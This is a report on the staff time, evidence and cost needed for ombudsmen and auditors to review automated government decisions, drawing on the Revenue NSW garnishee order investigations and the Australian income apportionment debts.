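# The cost to ombudsmen and auditors of reviewing automated government decisions

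## Who checks automated government decisions, and with what powers

Public bodies in many countries use software to decide who gets a benefit, a permit or a tax bill, and to cancel payments or claim them back. Two kinds of independent office review these decisions afterwards. An ombudsman investigates how public bodies treat people and makes recommendations, usually without power to overturn a decision. A public auditor (at national level, a "supreme audit institution") examines public bodies and reports to parliament. In this report, "overseer" means either one.

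Review burden means the staff time, skill, money and delay involved in reviewing decisions after a public body has made them. A system is opaque when the people who must judge it cannot see or understand how it works. Opacity comes in several kinds and usually adds to the burden, but an overseer could read every line of a system's rules and still lack the staff to check what happened to each of forty thousand claimants.

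### Administrative decisions and automated ones

An administrative decision is a public body's decision about a particular person's or firm's rights, payments or duties. For example, the New South Wales energy department makes one when it approves or rejects a household's application for money off its energy bill. The decision is automated if software makes all or part of it.

The NSW Ombudsman's *Compendium of ADM systems* (2024), which covers automated decision-making (ADM), lists both partly and fully automated systems at the energy department. A system called LARRY checks with the federal welfare agency whether an applicant holds a concession card, but an official then compares the name and address on the electricity bill by hand, so the automation is partial. Another system looks the household up in LARRY and in a sister system for families, and automatically determines whether it qualifies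 for a national bill relief payment. The department classes this system as fully automated. A household that LARRY wrongly turns down will presumably lose the bill relief payment too, and an investigator who starts from that second refusal has to work back through the first.

*Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (Weatherall, Henman and colleagues, 2024) counts software as partial automation if it recommends an outcome, guides an official through the steps, makes a preliminary assessment or gathers some of the facts. In a submission to government, *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2025), Australia's federal ombudsman, Iain Anderson, argues that the official who should be reviewing the software's output may simply be signing it off, because checking is hard and people come to trust systems. The NSW Ombudsman's *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector* (2024)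 describes agencies that assume a process involves no automated system if a human takes part at any point. An overseer therefore has to find out what the official actually did and can't rely on the agency's label.

Someone is legally responsible for a decision even when software makes it. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), guidance from the office that drafts Australia's federal bills, requires a bill that authorises automated decisions to nominate a responsible person by position or title. The bill usually treats the computer's decision as that person's own, though in a high-volume scheme they will almost never have seen the case. An investigator can ask the official who made an ordinary decision what they were thinking, but has only the records when nobody considered the claimant's case.

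How an investigator can review a system also depends on the type of software. A rule-based system applies rules that people wrote. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making Better Practice Guide* (2025) gives the example of a program that calculates a payment from a formula in legislation. Other systems use a model that has learned its rules from data, such as one that predicts from past cases which claims deserve a closer look. An investigator can compare written rules with the statute. A learned model has no line that corresponds to a section of an Act, so the investigator must judge it largely from its inputs, outputs and tests. Rule-based systems still need testing because, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman points out, disclosing the rules does not show that the code applies them correctly.

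### What an ombudsman can do

The Venice Commission's *Principles on the Protection and Promotion of the Ombudsman Institution* (2019) is the nearest thing to an international standard. The commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, counted ombudsmen in more than 140 states. Under its principles, anyone may complain to an ombudsman free of charge. The ombudsman may also investigate without a complaint, has an enforceable right to all relevant documents and databases, and can require officials to reply within a reasonable time.

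National laws differ in the details, but Australia's Ombudsman Act 1976 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025 version) is fairly typical. The federal ombudsman must in principle investigate a complaint about a department's administrative action, but may decline if the complainant knew of the action for more than a year, has not yet complained to the department, or could reasonably go to a tribunal or court. The ombudsman may also decline if an investigation "is not warranted having regard to all the circumstances", which lets an office with limited staff ration its work. An own-initiative investigation ("own motion" in Australia) needs no complaint and is typically prompted by systemic problems, according to AustLII's legal guide *Complaining about Commonwealth Decision Making*.

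The ombudsman has strong powers to obtain evidence. A written notice from the ombudsman can require people to hand over records or answer questions, and they cannot refuse because the material is legal advice to the department. The ombudsman's staff can enter offices. After giving notice, they can also log in to electronic records remotely, and a department head who fails to give them reasonable help commits an offence, unless helping would put the records or the system at unacceptable risk. The main exception to these powers is when the Attorney-General certifies that disclosure would be against the public interest, for example by harming defence or revealing Cabinet discussions.

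These powers extend to the department's contractors, and that is more than most affected people can manage for themselves. Anderson cites two cases from 2022 in which people used state freedom of information laws to ask how a vendor's program worked. One of the programs calculated private rental subsidies. Both requests failed, because the vendor held the information and the agency did not. (Those were cases under Victorian and New South Wales law, so the comparison with a federal ombudsman is a loose one.)

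Two weaknesses particularly affect the review of automated decisions. First, the evidence powers cover existing records and what people can tell the investigator. If the agency overwrote the data or didn't keep the version of the rules it used that day, a notice can't recover them, and none of these powers expressly allows an investigator to make an agency rerun its old software. Second, the federal ombudsman may not investigate the actions of ministers. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel lists the relevant minister among the usual choices for the person who legally "makes" the computer's decisions. On a plain reading, choosing the minister could prevent the ombudsman from investigating the decisions themselves, leaving only the department's work in building and running the system. It is unclear how this would work in practice.

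The investigation ends with a report. The ombudsman can find that an action was unlawful, unreasonable or based on a mistake of fact, or that it was lawful under an unjust rule. Before criticising anyone, the ombudsman must let them respond. In own-initiative investigations, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2021) also gives the head of the agency a formal chance to comment on the recommendations. If the agency then does nothing, the ombudsman can write to the Prime Minister and then to Parliament.

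New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet describes ombudsman recommendations there as not binding, and the Hobart Community Legal Service says Tasmania's ombudsman cannot force a department to accept one. Ombudsmen without binding powers have to persuade departments to act, which presumably takes better evidence than they would need if they could order a change.

### What a public auditor can do

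Public auditors work for parliament and can start an audit without a complaint. The National Audit Office's *State Audit in the European Union* (2005) describes European state auditors' shared role as giving parliament independent information, assurance and advice about the government's accounts. Auditors choose their own subjects. In Western Australia, neither Parliament nor the government may direct that choice, according to the Office of the Auditor General WA's *Topic selection*. PASAI's *Principle THREE*, a standard from the Pacific association of audit institutions, extends the same freedom to planning, reporting and follow-up.

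The IDI supports audit offices, and its *Principles of SAI Independence* calls for laws that let them do three types of audit. A financial audit checks whether the accounts are right, a compliance audit checks whether the public body followed the law, and a performance audit checks whether a programme works and is worth its cost. An automated benefit system could come up in any of these audits.

In a compliance audit, the auditor might draw a sample of payments, check each against the law and report how many were wrong and why. This is a good way to learn about thousands of decisions from a few hundred, but it does little for the individual claimant. Someone whose payment was wrong but fell outside the sample will hear nothing unless the agency looks for other errors, and auditors rarely take up a single person's case.

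### Other routes

A person affected by a decision often starts with internal review, in which another official in the same agency reconsiders it. A tribunal can usually decide the case afresh (merits review), while a court considers whether the decision was lawful. Data protection authorities police the use of personal data. It is not always clear how these routes fit together. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2026) tells departments to work out whether a decision that an official substitutes for the computer's is itself open to merits review. Once a complainant has gone to a tribunal or court, the federal ombudsman must normally leave the case alone.

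### Three aims of later review

People who ask for "review" of an automated decision may want a judgment on that decision, a judgment on the system that made it, or repair of the harm. Australia's federal ombudsman can work towards each by recommending that an agency cancel or vary a decision, change the rule or practice behind it, or put right its effects.

In August 2025 the federal ombudsman reported on automatic cancellations of income support that were made without considering the job seeker's circumstances. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* summarises the report under a title that includes the words "when the law is changed but the system isn't".

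To judge one such cancellation, a reviewer needs the person's data, the law in force on the day, and some account of the circumstances that nobody considered. The reviewer has to repeat most of this work for each person, so the total grows with the number of cases.

Assessing the system, rather than a single decision, requires the specification, the code or a set of test cases, the history of changes, and the date the law changed. Hardly any of this is in a claimant's file. The work takes more technical skill, and most of it comes at the start, but a fault found in the rules is relevant to every decision the agency made with them.

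To correct faulty automated decisions, an agency needs a list of everyone affected and a way to reach them. It can then remake each decision individually or apply one measure to the whole group, such as a large-scale waiver. The Commonwealth Ombudsman wants agencies to plan for both before they switch a system on.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Proof that the software ignored people's circumstances does not show that a particular job seeker would have kept the payment if an official had considered theirs. One correct decision is weak evidence that the system works, since even a badly faulty program gets the easy cases right. An auditor can estimate an error rate from a sample without being able to identify most of the people who are owed money.

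### How much there is to check: the New South Wales count

Agencies in New South Wales have no general duty to report their automated systems, so the state's ombudsman commissioned a university team, Weatherall and colleagues, to find out what they were using. The team surveyed 206 state departments and agencies and the 128 local councils. Of the 77 state bodies that answered, 46 reported using or planning at least one system, as did 14 of the 35 councils that answered. Together, these 60 bodies reported 213 systems.

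After the survey closed in October 2023, the NSW Ombudsman saw obvious gaps, including principal departments that had not replied, and sent every department the list so far. All of them responded, and the total rose to 275 systems, 198 in state government and 77 in councils. Government News' *Government watchdog updates ADM guidelines* and the Information and Privacy Commission NSW both mistakenly give 275 as the number of agencies.

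The true number of systems could be much higher. Participation in the survey was voluntary, and Cyber Daily's *NSW public sector using or developing over 275 ADM and AI tools* (2024) reports that roughly a quarter of the state's 439 public bodies took part and that another 702 possible tools were found outside the survey. Few departments had a single unit that could see all their systems. Some officials also told the NSW Ombudsman informally that colleagues might be holding back for fear of scrutiny.

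But the list also includes too much. Agencies decided for themselves what belonged on it, and the NSW Ombudsman included everything they sent. Some entries don't make decisions about people, such as software that recognises the calls of rare grasswrens, a forecast of coastal waves, and cameras used to look for rodents on Lord Howe Island. Other systems were still being planned.

So the figure of 275 is decent evidence that automation is widespread, but a poor guide to the review burden. To estimate that burden, an overseer would want to know how many decisions each system makes, but the published list gives only each system's agency, name, status and technology, with a short description.

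Weatherall and colleagues got more detail from 26 follow-up surveys. Full automation was rare, and in most cases a human either had to act before a decision took effect or could still step in. Agencies commonly tested their systems for accuracy, but fewer than half of the systems had any legal input during design. The NSW Ombudsman found little evidence of external audit or outside legal review, so an investigator who examines one of these systems may well be the first outsider to check whether it complies with the law.

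## Rebuilding a single automated decision

Before investigators can judge an automated decision, they have to reconstruct it by establishing which data, rules, law and human steps produced it.

Revenue NSW, which collects taxes and fines for the state of New South Wales, has a well-documented automated system. Since 2016 the agency has used software to issue garnishee orders, which require a bank to hand over money from a debtor's account. The NSW Ombudsman's *Annexure A* (2021) describes the software, and the agency helped write that description and agreed it was accurate.

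### The steps

The investigator starts by identifying the decision and every system that contributed to it. When a debtor complains that money has vanished from a bank account, several decisions lie behind the loss. At Revenue NSW, a database called the Fines Enforcement System held each debtor's record. A second program, the Debt Profile Report, chose the next action for each debtor, such as a text message, a garnishee order or the seizure of property. If it was a garnishee order, the bank's own software then looked for an account and transferred the money. Federal law protects some recently paid welfare money from these orders, and Revenue NSW regarded that protection as the banks' responsibility, so a complaint about lost welfare money might concern the bank's actions. Even simple software can take a lot of work to map. In *Avoiding (and investigating) automated maladministration*, the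 NSW Ombudsman, Paul Miller (2023), noted that the royal commission on Robodebt, a federal scheme that raised welfare debts without legal power, brought in the consultants Deloitte to map the process.

An investigator next needs the law in force on the date of the decision, including regulations, court rulings on its meaning, and the document that gave a particular official the power to decide. The NSW Ombudsman's *Section 31 Special Report Revenue NSW Appendices* reproduces extracts from three such documents for fines, dated June 2016, March 2017 and October 2019. An investigator reviewing a 2018 order would need the 2017 document. These documents can set odd limits. Under the 2019 one, a fairly junior official could make a garnishee order but could not refund more than $500 of the money.

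The investigator also needs the version of the rules and settings in use that day. The Debt Profile Report applied more than 130 rules, and Revenue NSW kept revising them. Some revisions changed only a number, such as the minimum balance the agency tells banks to leave in the account. According to the NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024), that minimum rose from $447.70 in 2016 to $587.50 in 2024. From September 2018 the agency also ran a model trained on past cases to predict which debtors were vulnerable. The software excluded debtors from the bank orders if their predicted likelihood of being vulnerable was above 35 per cent. To check why a particular debtor was not excluded, an investigator would need the trained model as it stood at the time, because the debtor's score can't be calculated from a description of the model.

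Recovering the input data is probably the hardest step. The Debt Profile Report drew on more than 120 data items about each debtor and reassessed everyone daily. If a file had no date of birth, the software did not select a garnishee order, because the debtor might be a child. If someone later entered the date, the debtor might qualify for one the next day. Some of the data came from other agencies. The roads agency's records confirmed addresses, and the vulnerability model used a list of public housing addresses and the statistics bureau's scores for each area.

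The banks could accept only a limited number of orders each night, so debtors waited in a queue, and a long queue could lead to a debtor facing a different kind of enforcement. An investigator would therefore need data about the other people in the queue to show exactly why the software selected a particular debtor on a particular day.

An investigator also has to establish who approved the decision, what information they had, and whether they changed anything. On 23 March 2020 the software selected 7,386 debtors for garnishee orders. A check flagged one company, and staff took it off the list to deal with by hand. If an investigator reran the selection rules without knowing this, the results would include the company and wouldn't match the final list.

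Once the investigator has all of this, they can attempt a replay, which means running the original rules on the original data to see whether the same result comes out. If it does, the investigator has probably found the right rules and data; otherwise, something is missing or somebody intervened. The investigator must still compare the result with what the law required, because a replay also repeats any legal mistake in the original decision.

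Finally, the investigator traces what the agency told the person and what happened to them next. Revenue NSW sent warnings about the unpaid fine but gave no notice or reasons when it made the order, so debtors typically found out when they saw money missing from their accounts. If the bank sent too little to cover the debt, the software could issue up to sixteen further orders to the big four banks over the next year.

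Sometimes the fault is a letter that was never sent. Miller described a driver who faced a suspension when their licence was about to expire. The state's transport software sent a suspension notice only if the licence had at least 35 days left to run. Otherwise, it did nothing until the driver applied for a renewal. This driver knew a suspension was coming and put off renewing for months. The suspension didn't start until they applied, so they were off the road for far longer than necessary.

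### Explaining, replaying, re-deciding and repairing

Reviewing a single decision can involve four tasks, which need different evidence.

To tell a person why a decision came out as it did, a reviewer needs the data the software used and the rule that determined the outcome. Software can produce most of an explanation if it logs which rules it applied, though someone should check that the explanation is true and that the person can follow it. Explaining is harder with a learned model, which may output little more than a score.

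Replaying a decision requires the exact rules, settings and data used to make it, and a working copy of the software. If the agency has kept all of these, a computer can do almost all of the work, even for thousands of cases.

Re-deciding means deciding the case afresh as the law required at the time, including any judgment the system left out. The reviewer may need evidence that the system never held, such as what the claimant would have told an official who asked. A machine can do the arithmetic and test fixed conditions, but if the law requires an official to be satisfied of something, a human has to consider it.

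Repairing a decision means putting right its effects, so the reviewer needs to know what the person lost, including any resulting fees or debts. Software can calculate and pay arrears, but somebody has to ask the claimant to find out that they borrowed money to cover the rent.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, Ruth claims a housing benefit that pays up to $600 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $190. Ruth earns $490 a fortnight, $300 over the threshold, so she loses $150 and receives $450.

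In March Ruth's employer swaps two digits and reports her income to the tax office as $940. The benefit agency's software picks up the figure and cuts her payment from $450 to $225. The employer corrects the report four weeks later, and the software restores the full payment but doesn't make up the two short ones, so Ruth has lost $450. In September she complains to the ombudsman.

Suppose also that the law allows a cut only when an official is satisfied that the income figure is reliable. An official approved Ruth's cut in a batch of 300.

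If the agency kept every record, the investigator finds Ruth's reported income of $940, the date that figure arrived and the rules that applied in March. Rerunning the decision gives $225, so the software did what its designers intended. The fault was in the official's review. According to the log, the official approved all 300 cuts in four minutes and never opened Ruth's file, even though her reported income had almost doubled in a fortnight. A phone call would have cleared up the error. The investigator can recommend that the agency treat her income as $490, pay her the missing $450 and ask whether she was charged any late fees on her rent.

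Suppose the agency's database keeps only the latest income figure, so the correction overwrote the $940. A replay gives $450, but Ruth's bank statement shows she received $225. The investigator can't tell whether the software misread the data, applied an out-of-date rule or used a figure that has since been overwritten.

The investigator can work backwards from the payment to the income figure the system used. A payment of $225 is $375 below the maximum, which at 50 cents in the dollar means $750 of income above the threshold, or $940 in all. The true figure was $490, so $940 looks very much like a typing error. But the calculation is valid only if the rules were working properly, which is part of what the investigator is supposed to be checking, and a deduction for an old debt could have produced the same payment. (If the payment had been cut to zero, the investigator could work out only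 that the income figure was $1,390 or more.) So the investigator tries other versions of the rules, asks the tax office what it sent in March, and asks the employer for its payroll reports.

Ruth and the hours in this table are invented. The hours are guesses at what a trained investigator who already knew the system might need.

| Step | Hours if the agency kept every record | Hours if it overwrote the old figure |
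|---|---|---|
| Identify the decision and the systems | 1 | 1 |
| Find the law on the date | 1 | 1 |
| Find the rules and settings | 1 | 3 |
| Recover the income data | 1 | 12 |
| Trace what the official did | 1 | 2 |
| Replay | 1 | 4 |
| Compare the result with the law | 2 | 4 |
| Trace letters and losses | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 29 |

Losing one number nearly triples the investigator's work, to 29 hours, and waiting for the tax office could add weeks. Some of the extra hours go to later steps. For example, the official's screen took its figure from the same database, so the investigator also has no record of what the official saw. The conclusion is weaker too, because the investigator can say only that the software probably used $940.

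The agency can still work out how much it owes Ruth without knowing why it underpaid her. Her payslips show what she earned and her bank statements show what she received, which is enough to calculate that she is owed $450. If she only wants the money, most of the 29 hours are unnecessary. But an ombudsman who wants to know whether other claimants lost money in the same way can't skip them as easily.

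### The Revenue NSW investigations

The real case took much longer, and what the investigators lacked was a record of what officials had been thinking.

Revenue NSW issued 6,905 garnishee orders in 2010–11 and 1,517,748 in 2017–18. The number of debtors was far smaller, since the software sent orders to one bank after another until it found an account. Complaints that the ombudsman's office could act on rose from 38 in 2011–12 to 220 in 2014–15. Many complainants accepted that they owed the fine but were upset because they had found out at the checkout that they couldn't pay for groceries. At first neither they nor the ombudsman's staff knew that software was involved.

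In March 2016 the office opened an investigation into hardship. While it ran, Revenue NSW introduced the minimum balance and the vulnerability model, and stopped charging debtors $65 for every order. Complaints fell to 40 in 2018–19. In December 2018 the office suggested that the agency get outside legal advice on whether the Fines Act allowed it to automate the orders. Instead, in March 2019, Revenue NSW added a step in which an official approved each day's list. The office closed the investigation that May, partly because the agency had promised to check its system against federal guidance then being revised. In November the office learned that the revised guidance hadn't appeared, and that the agency still had no legal advice and thought it needed none.

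The NSW Ombudsman's office therefore sought its own legal advice. Its staff and Revenue NSW wrote an agreed statement of facts, which follows a fine through twelve steps, from its entry into the database to the reassessment after a bank replies. The office then asked two barristers, James Emmett and Myles Pulsford, about the original system and each of its three modifications separately. Their opinion arrived in October 2020, eleven months after the office learned that Revenue NSW had no legal advice.

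Under the Fines Act, Revenue NSW may make a garnishee order only if "satisfied" that the law authorises enforcement against that debtor. The barristers thought a person had to be satisfied of this. Between 2016 and March 2019, the software sent the orders without anyone making that judgment, so they considered the process unlawful.

The barristers doubted that the new approval step was enough to fix this. The official received a summary report with a row of traffic lights, which showed whether everyone on the list met the conditions for an order. The software had already applied those conditions when it made the list, so the lights were almost always green. The barristers thought that an official who approved thousands of orders just because the lights were green was not really deciding anything.

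Revenue NSW then revised the report twice, in May 2021 and in early 2022, the second time on the advice of the state's Crown Solicitor. Emmett gave two more opinions, in September 2022 and May 2023, and still considered the process unlawful. In a speech that month, Miller said a court was unlikely to disagree with such an eminent barrister. The office opened a second investigation in June 2023. In August, the state's Solicitor General, advising Revenue NSW with another barrister, concluded that the current version was lawful.

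The lawyers agreed that officials could approve orders in batches but could not rubber-stamp the software's output. They disagreed about how much an official had to consider. Emmett believed that the official had to consider whether seizing property or placing a charge on land would be better, and might also have a discretion to do nothing. The Solicitor General thought that the official only had to be satisfied that the law authorised enforcement, and that the revised report gave them what they needed for that. However, the Solicitor General conceded that a court might find it artificial to say that anyone could think about thousands of debtors at once.

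The NSW Ombudsman adopted the Solicitor General's view, partly because it is reasonable for a state agency to rely on its Solicitor General, but questioned one of the arguments behind it. The Solicitor General had argued that Parliament was unlikely to have required a fuller assessment of each case, because officials have so many to decide. But the software was largely responsible for that volume, and the ombudsman pointed out that it would be circular to use today's volume as evidence of what Parliament meant in 1996.

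In April 2024 the ombudsman made these findings on the recovery of fines:

| Period | What the official did | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to March 2019 | Nothing when the software issued the order | Contrary to law |
| March 2019 to May 2021 | Approved a daily list after looking at the traffic lights | Wrong, but no ruling on legality |
| May 2021 to March 2022 | The same, with more checks and a statement that the legal conditions were met | Wrong, but no ruling on legality |
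| From March 2022 | Also ticked a box to confirm being satisfied, with an explanation of each light | No adverse finding |

The two middle rows cover three years, though Revenue NSW suspended the system for much of that time. The Solicitor General hadn't considered those versions of the system. Revenue NSW argued that a decision's lawfulness depended on whether officials had actually thought about it, not on the quality of the form, and said that they had. The ombudsman accepted the argument and had no testimony from officials to contradict the claim. The reports from those years didn't show what the officials had understood or considered. The ombudsman could therefore find only that Revenue NSW had acted wrongly by using a system that gave officials no clear basis for their decisions and kept no full record of them. A backup might still hold the figure missing in Ruth's case, but no backup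 would contain an official's reasoning.

The second investigation also revealed that Revenue NSW had used the same software for two years to collect other debts to the state, such as ambulance bills, under a different Act with a broader discretion. None of the legal opinions dealt with that Act specifically. The ombudsman found that this use of the software was contrary to law in the year when the process was fully automated, and that there was an unacceptable risk that the orders made the following year were unlawful.

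Revenue NSW received the provisional findings in December 2023 and made two rounds of submissions, and the office then consulted the minister. The final report came out on 30 April 2024, just over eight years after the first investigation began. The office had no investigation open for about four of those years, from May 2019 to June 2023, and some of the delay came from waiting for other people. But the second investigation alone took eleven months, even though it began with an agreed statement of facts and three legal opinions.

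This work established how the system had operated and which versions were lawful, but the ombudsman did not re-decide individual orders. The recommendations covered the summary report, instructions to banks and information for debtors, but not refunds of the money taken unlawfully between 2016 and 2019. One likely reason is that, as the ombudsman noted, a debtor who proved an order unlawful would still owe the fine. The office had also sent the individual complaints it received from 2021 onwards to Revenue NSW or to the financial complaints authority without investigating them.

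The NSW Government announced that Revenue NSW would carry out all the recommendations. The Audit Office of NSW looked at part of the system again in *Revenue NSW's administration of hardship assistance* (2025). According to iTnews' *Revenue NSW directed to document its AI risk*, the auditors found that the agency had not revisited its risk assessments for the garnishee system since 2023, and gave it until October 2026 to update them and document how accurate it expected its tools to be. Cyber Daily quotes their finding that the vulnerability model's accuracy was 83 per cent in April 2025, compared with a reported 97 per cent in July 2021. Revenue NSW had set no target, so the auditors couldn't tell whether 83 per cent was good enough.

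## What it costs to review one decision and to review them all

In the invented example, reviewing Ruth's benefit cut took 10 hours with complete records and 29 hours without them. Reviewing 40,000 decisions made by the same software might take less than 40,000 times as long, because the reviewers have to learn how the system works only once.

### A simple model

The cost of a review is roughly:

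Total cost = F + n × c

F is the cost of understanding the system, which includes mapping the software, getting legal advice and finding out which rules applied when. The number of decisions under review is n, and c is the cost of reviewing each further decision once reviewers know the system. F and c can be measured in hours or money.

The Revenue NSW investigations were nearly all F, and n was zero because the ombudsman re-decided no individual orders.

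If the agency has kept all the data and the law leaves nothing to an official's judgment, c can be close to zero. Someone corrects the program, tests it and runs it on all 40,000 cases, and the biggest expense per case may be the letter. But if a reviewer has to search for missing evidence, or the law requires an official to use judgment, c can be hours or days of work. The original decision may have been cheap only because the software accepted any income figure it received, while a reviewer has to check whether the figure was right.

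A small share of difficult cases can account for most of the cost. Suppose a computer can recheck 95 per cent of the 40,000 decisions and the other 2,000 need 29 hours each. Those 2,000 cases would take 58,000 hours, or about 39 years for one investigator working 1,500 hours a year.

Under the model, an overseer with a budget of B can review (B − F) / c of the N decisions, which is a share of (B − F) / (N × c), up to 100 per cent. If B is smaller than F, the overseer cannot afford to review any.

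For example, a team of ten investigators has 15,000 hours a year. If it needs 3,000 hours to understand the system, it has 12,000 left. At 10 hours a case, the team can review 1,200 of the 40,000 decisions, or 3 per cent. At 29 hours a case, it can review about 410, or 1 per cent, and would need 25 investigators to review 1,200. Even with good records, the team would take about 27 years to review all 40,000 by hand.

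The formula leaves out the burden on everyone else, such as claimants who must look for old payslips and employers who must search their archives. It also leaves out the harm done while people wait. Both were large in Australia, where the government had to decide what to do about millions of old welfare debts.

### Spreading earnings across fortnights

Services Australia, which pays social security benefits, and its predecessors used a method called income apportionment for about thirty years to work out whether people with jobs had been overpaid. The Department of Social Services accepts in its *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* that the method was generally unlawful until the rules changed on 7 December 2020.

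Before that date, the law counted earnings in the benefit fortnight in which a person "first earned, derived or received" them. But employers' pay periods often began on a different day from the benefit fortnight. If the agency later checked someone's payments against a payslip that showed only a total, it couldn't tell how much of the money belonged to each fortnight. It therefore spread the total evenly over the days in the pay period, which could put some earnings in the wrong benefit fortnight. The law allowed averaging within a benefit fortnight but not across two.

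Moving earnings between fortnights can change the total benefit, because payments don't fall in a straight line as income rises. Ruth's invented benefit pays up to $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $190. Someone who earns $2,000 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should receive nothing for the first and $600 for the second. If the agency spreads the earnings as $1,000 in each fortnight, it calculates two payments of $195, or $390 in all, and claims back $210 that the person was entitled to.

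The error can also favour the claimant. A person who earns $380 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should lose $95, but would lose nothing if the same income were spread evenly at $190 a fortnight.

*Miscalculation*, Klapdor's explainer for Australia's Parliamentary Library, gives a more realistic example. A JobSeeker recipient has casual work, and three of the employer's pay periods overlap two benefit fortnights. At March 2020 rates, the recipient's reported earnings would have given a total benefit of $526.50 over the four weeks. Apportioning the earnings gave $463.80, so a review using that method would have found an overpayment of $62.70.

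It is unclear from the official accounts how much of the arithmetic was automated. Klapdor describes apportionment as something that happened when the agency reviewed a person's entitlement, and the federal ombudsman blamed decision-makers for misapplying the law, which suggests that officials chose the method. Income apportionment is therefore weak evidence about automation, but much better evidence about the cost of undoing a common-cause error, meaning one fault in rules, data or legal reading that makes many decisions wrong in the same way. An automated system can produce such errors very quickly.

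Unlike Robodebt, which averaged tax office data without checking when people had earned the money, income apportionment started from real payslips. The method was not secret, but departmental officials told a Senate committee that they couldn't establish when or why it began.

### How many debts, and how wrong they were

Questions at a Senate hearing alerted the government to the problem in October 2020, and several tribunal rulings against the method followed in early 2021. By the time Services Australia told the federal ombudsman about the problem in February 2023, it had identified about 100,000 cases. By August the count was about 108,000, made up of paused requests for reviews or explanations and possible debts the agency had not yet assessed.

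The department's analysis, which also covers old debts, gives a far higher figure of about 5.5 million potentially affected debts, worth $4.4 billion and belonging to around 3 million people. The median debt is $330, and the debts are 19 years old on average. People have already repaid 97 per cent of the debts, and over half belong to people who no longer receive benefits. The roughly 148,000 debts still outstanding when the agency paused recovery are much larger, at $7,880 on average.

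The 5.5 million debts involve earnings from before December 2020, for payments and periods where apportionment was probably unlawful. Services Australia says it can't tell which of them were calculated with that method without opening each file. Presumably its debt database records how much a person owed but not how an official spread the income on the payslips across fortnights. A reviewer has to compare the payslip dates with the benefit fortnights and check whether any evidence showed which days the person had worked.

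Anderson (2023), in *Accountability in Action*, accepted that checking every file would be a heavy burden, but did not think this excused the agencies for doing so little to find out the scale of the problem. Nearly three years after learning of the problem, they had not begun to check a sample of old debts. They started in August 2023, while the ombudsman was investigating.

Services Australia eventually examined 970 debts involving employment income. It found that 614 of them, or 63 per cent, had used apportionment (with a margin of error of about three percentage points if the sample was random). It could recalculate only 409 of the 614, because the other files didn't contain enough information about earnings. The results were:

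| Result of recalculating | Debts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lower, but still a debt | 243 | 59% |
| Reduced to nothing, or the agency owed the person money | 29 | 7% |
| Higher | 126 | 31% |
| No change | 11 | 3% |

The Parliamentary Library's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Bill 2025* (2025), a briefing for members of parliament, draws on the agency's internal report. Among debts that fell but did not disappear, the median reduction was $99.14 and the average was $194.11, so some people had lost well over $100.

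The agency separately sampled debts that had gone to a tribunal. Apportionment had affected 80 per cent of those involving employment income, and among the debts that fell, the median reduction was $351.99. These debts covered longer periods, which probably partly explains the larger errors.

Even the recalculated figures were approximate. According to the Parliamentary Library, only about 5 per cent of the recalculations used information showing the exact days people earned the money. Most counted earnings in the fortnight when the employer paid them. Services Australia didn't contact employers or banks to fill the gaps, and the sample contained no debts from before 2003 and no family payments.

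### The official price of recalculating everything

The agency would first have to open 5.5 million files to recalculate all the affected debts. For each debt calculated using apportionment, officials would look for better evidence of earnings, work out the debt again and refund any excess. Services Australia's *Addressing income apportionment* (2024) describes the order in which officials looked for evidence in a small number of reviews that the agency restarted that year. They looked first for payslips with daily earnings, then for payslips showing the date of payment, then for bank statements with other evidence. If none of these was available, they used whatever the person had originally reported.

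Services Australia told the department that recalculating a simple debt takes 7.5 hours on average and a complex one takes 30 hours. With the waiting time between steps, the process can last about two months. The department concluded that recalculating every affected debt would take thousands of officials many years.

If 63 per cent of the 5.5 million debts need recalculating, the work would take between 26 million and 104 million hours, not counting the time spent finding those debts. At 1,500 hours a year each, one official would need between 17,000 and 70,000 years, and 5,000 officials would need between 3.5 and 14 years.

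The analysis gives no figure for what this would cost the agency. It does give $1,422 million over ten years, but that is the cost to everyone else:

- Three million people spend an average of four hours each dealing with the agency, and 3 per cent of them spend another 20 hours on an appeal. At $37 an hour, this comes to about $511 million.
- Employers and banks answer 2.6 million requests for old records, at four hours each and $85.17 an hour. This is about $891 million, or more than 60 per cent of the total.
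- Community organisations spend about $20 million helping people.

If the agency's staff time is also worth $85.17 an hour, the rate the analysis uses for organisations, recalculating a simple debt would cost the agency roughly $640, and a complex one $2,560. The total for the affected debts would be between $2.2 billion and $8.9 billion. The government seems to have had a similar figure in mind, since the minister told parliament that recalculation would divert resources "totalling billions of dollars" from frontline services.

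On these figures, a simple recalculation costs more than six times the median correction and almost twice the median debt.

### The other options and the chosen scheme

The department compared six options. Senior officials scored each one for fairness and timeliness from the point of view of six groups, including people with affected debts, employers and the wider public.

| Option | Cost to people, firms and community groups over ten years | Officials' total score |
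|---|---|---|
| Leave the paused debts on hold indefinitely | No added cost | −3 |
| Waive and refund every debt that might be affected | Saves $18.2 million | −1 |
| Find and recalculate every affected debt | $1,422 million | −8 |
| Pass a law making past apportionment valid | $2.8 million | 1 |
| Validate, and take up to $200 off each paused debt | $2.8 million, less a saving of $3.57 million | 1 |
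| Validate, and pay compensation to those who apply | $2.8 million, plus $55.9 million | 2 |

Leaving the debts on hold keeps people in uncertainty, and the analysis includes a dollar estimate of that harm. About 160,000 recoveries, reviews and requests for explanations were on hold. If each pause reduced someone's quality of life by just 0.5 per cent, the harm would be worth $196 million a year.

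A complete waiver would have spared the agency from recalculating anything. The department objected that it would refund many genuine overpayments, as well as the 37 per cent of debts that had never involved apportionment. It also thought that refunds would take thousands of staff many years, because millions of people had changed their address or bank account. (Federal ombudsman Anderson had suggested considering a large-scale waiver in 2023, when the agencies were talking about a little over 100,000 cases.)

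The scores are a poor basis for choosing between the last three options. Each group counts equally, so employers and banks count as much as the people with affected debts. The totals are also rounded. Averaging the officials' scores for fairness and timeliness and adding the averages gives 1.5 for the chosen option, 1 for the partial waiver and 0.5 for validation alone. If one official had scored one group differently, the order could have changed.

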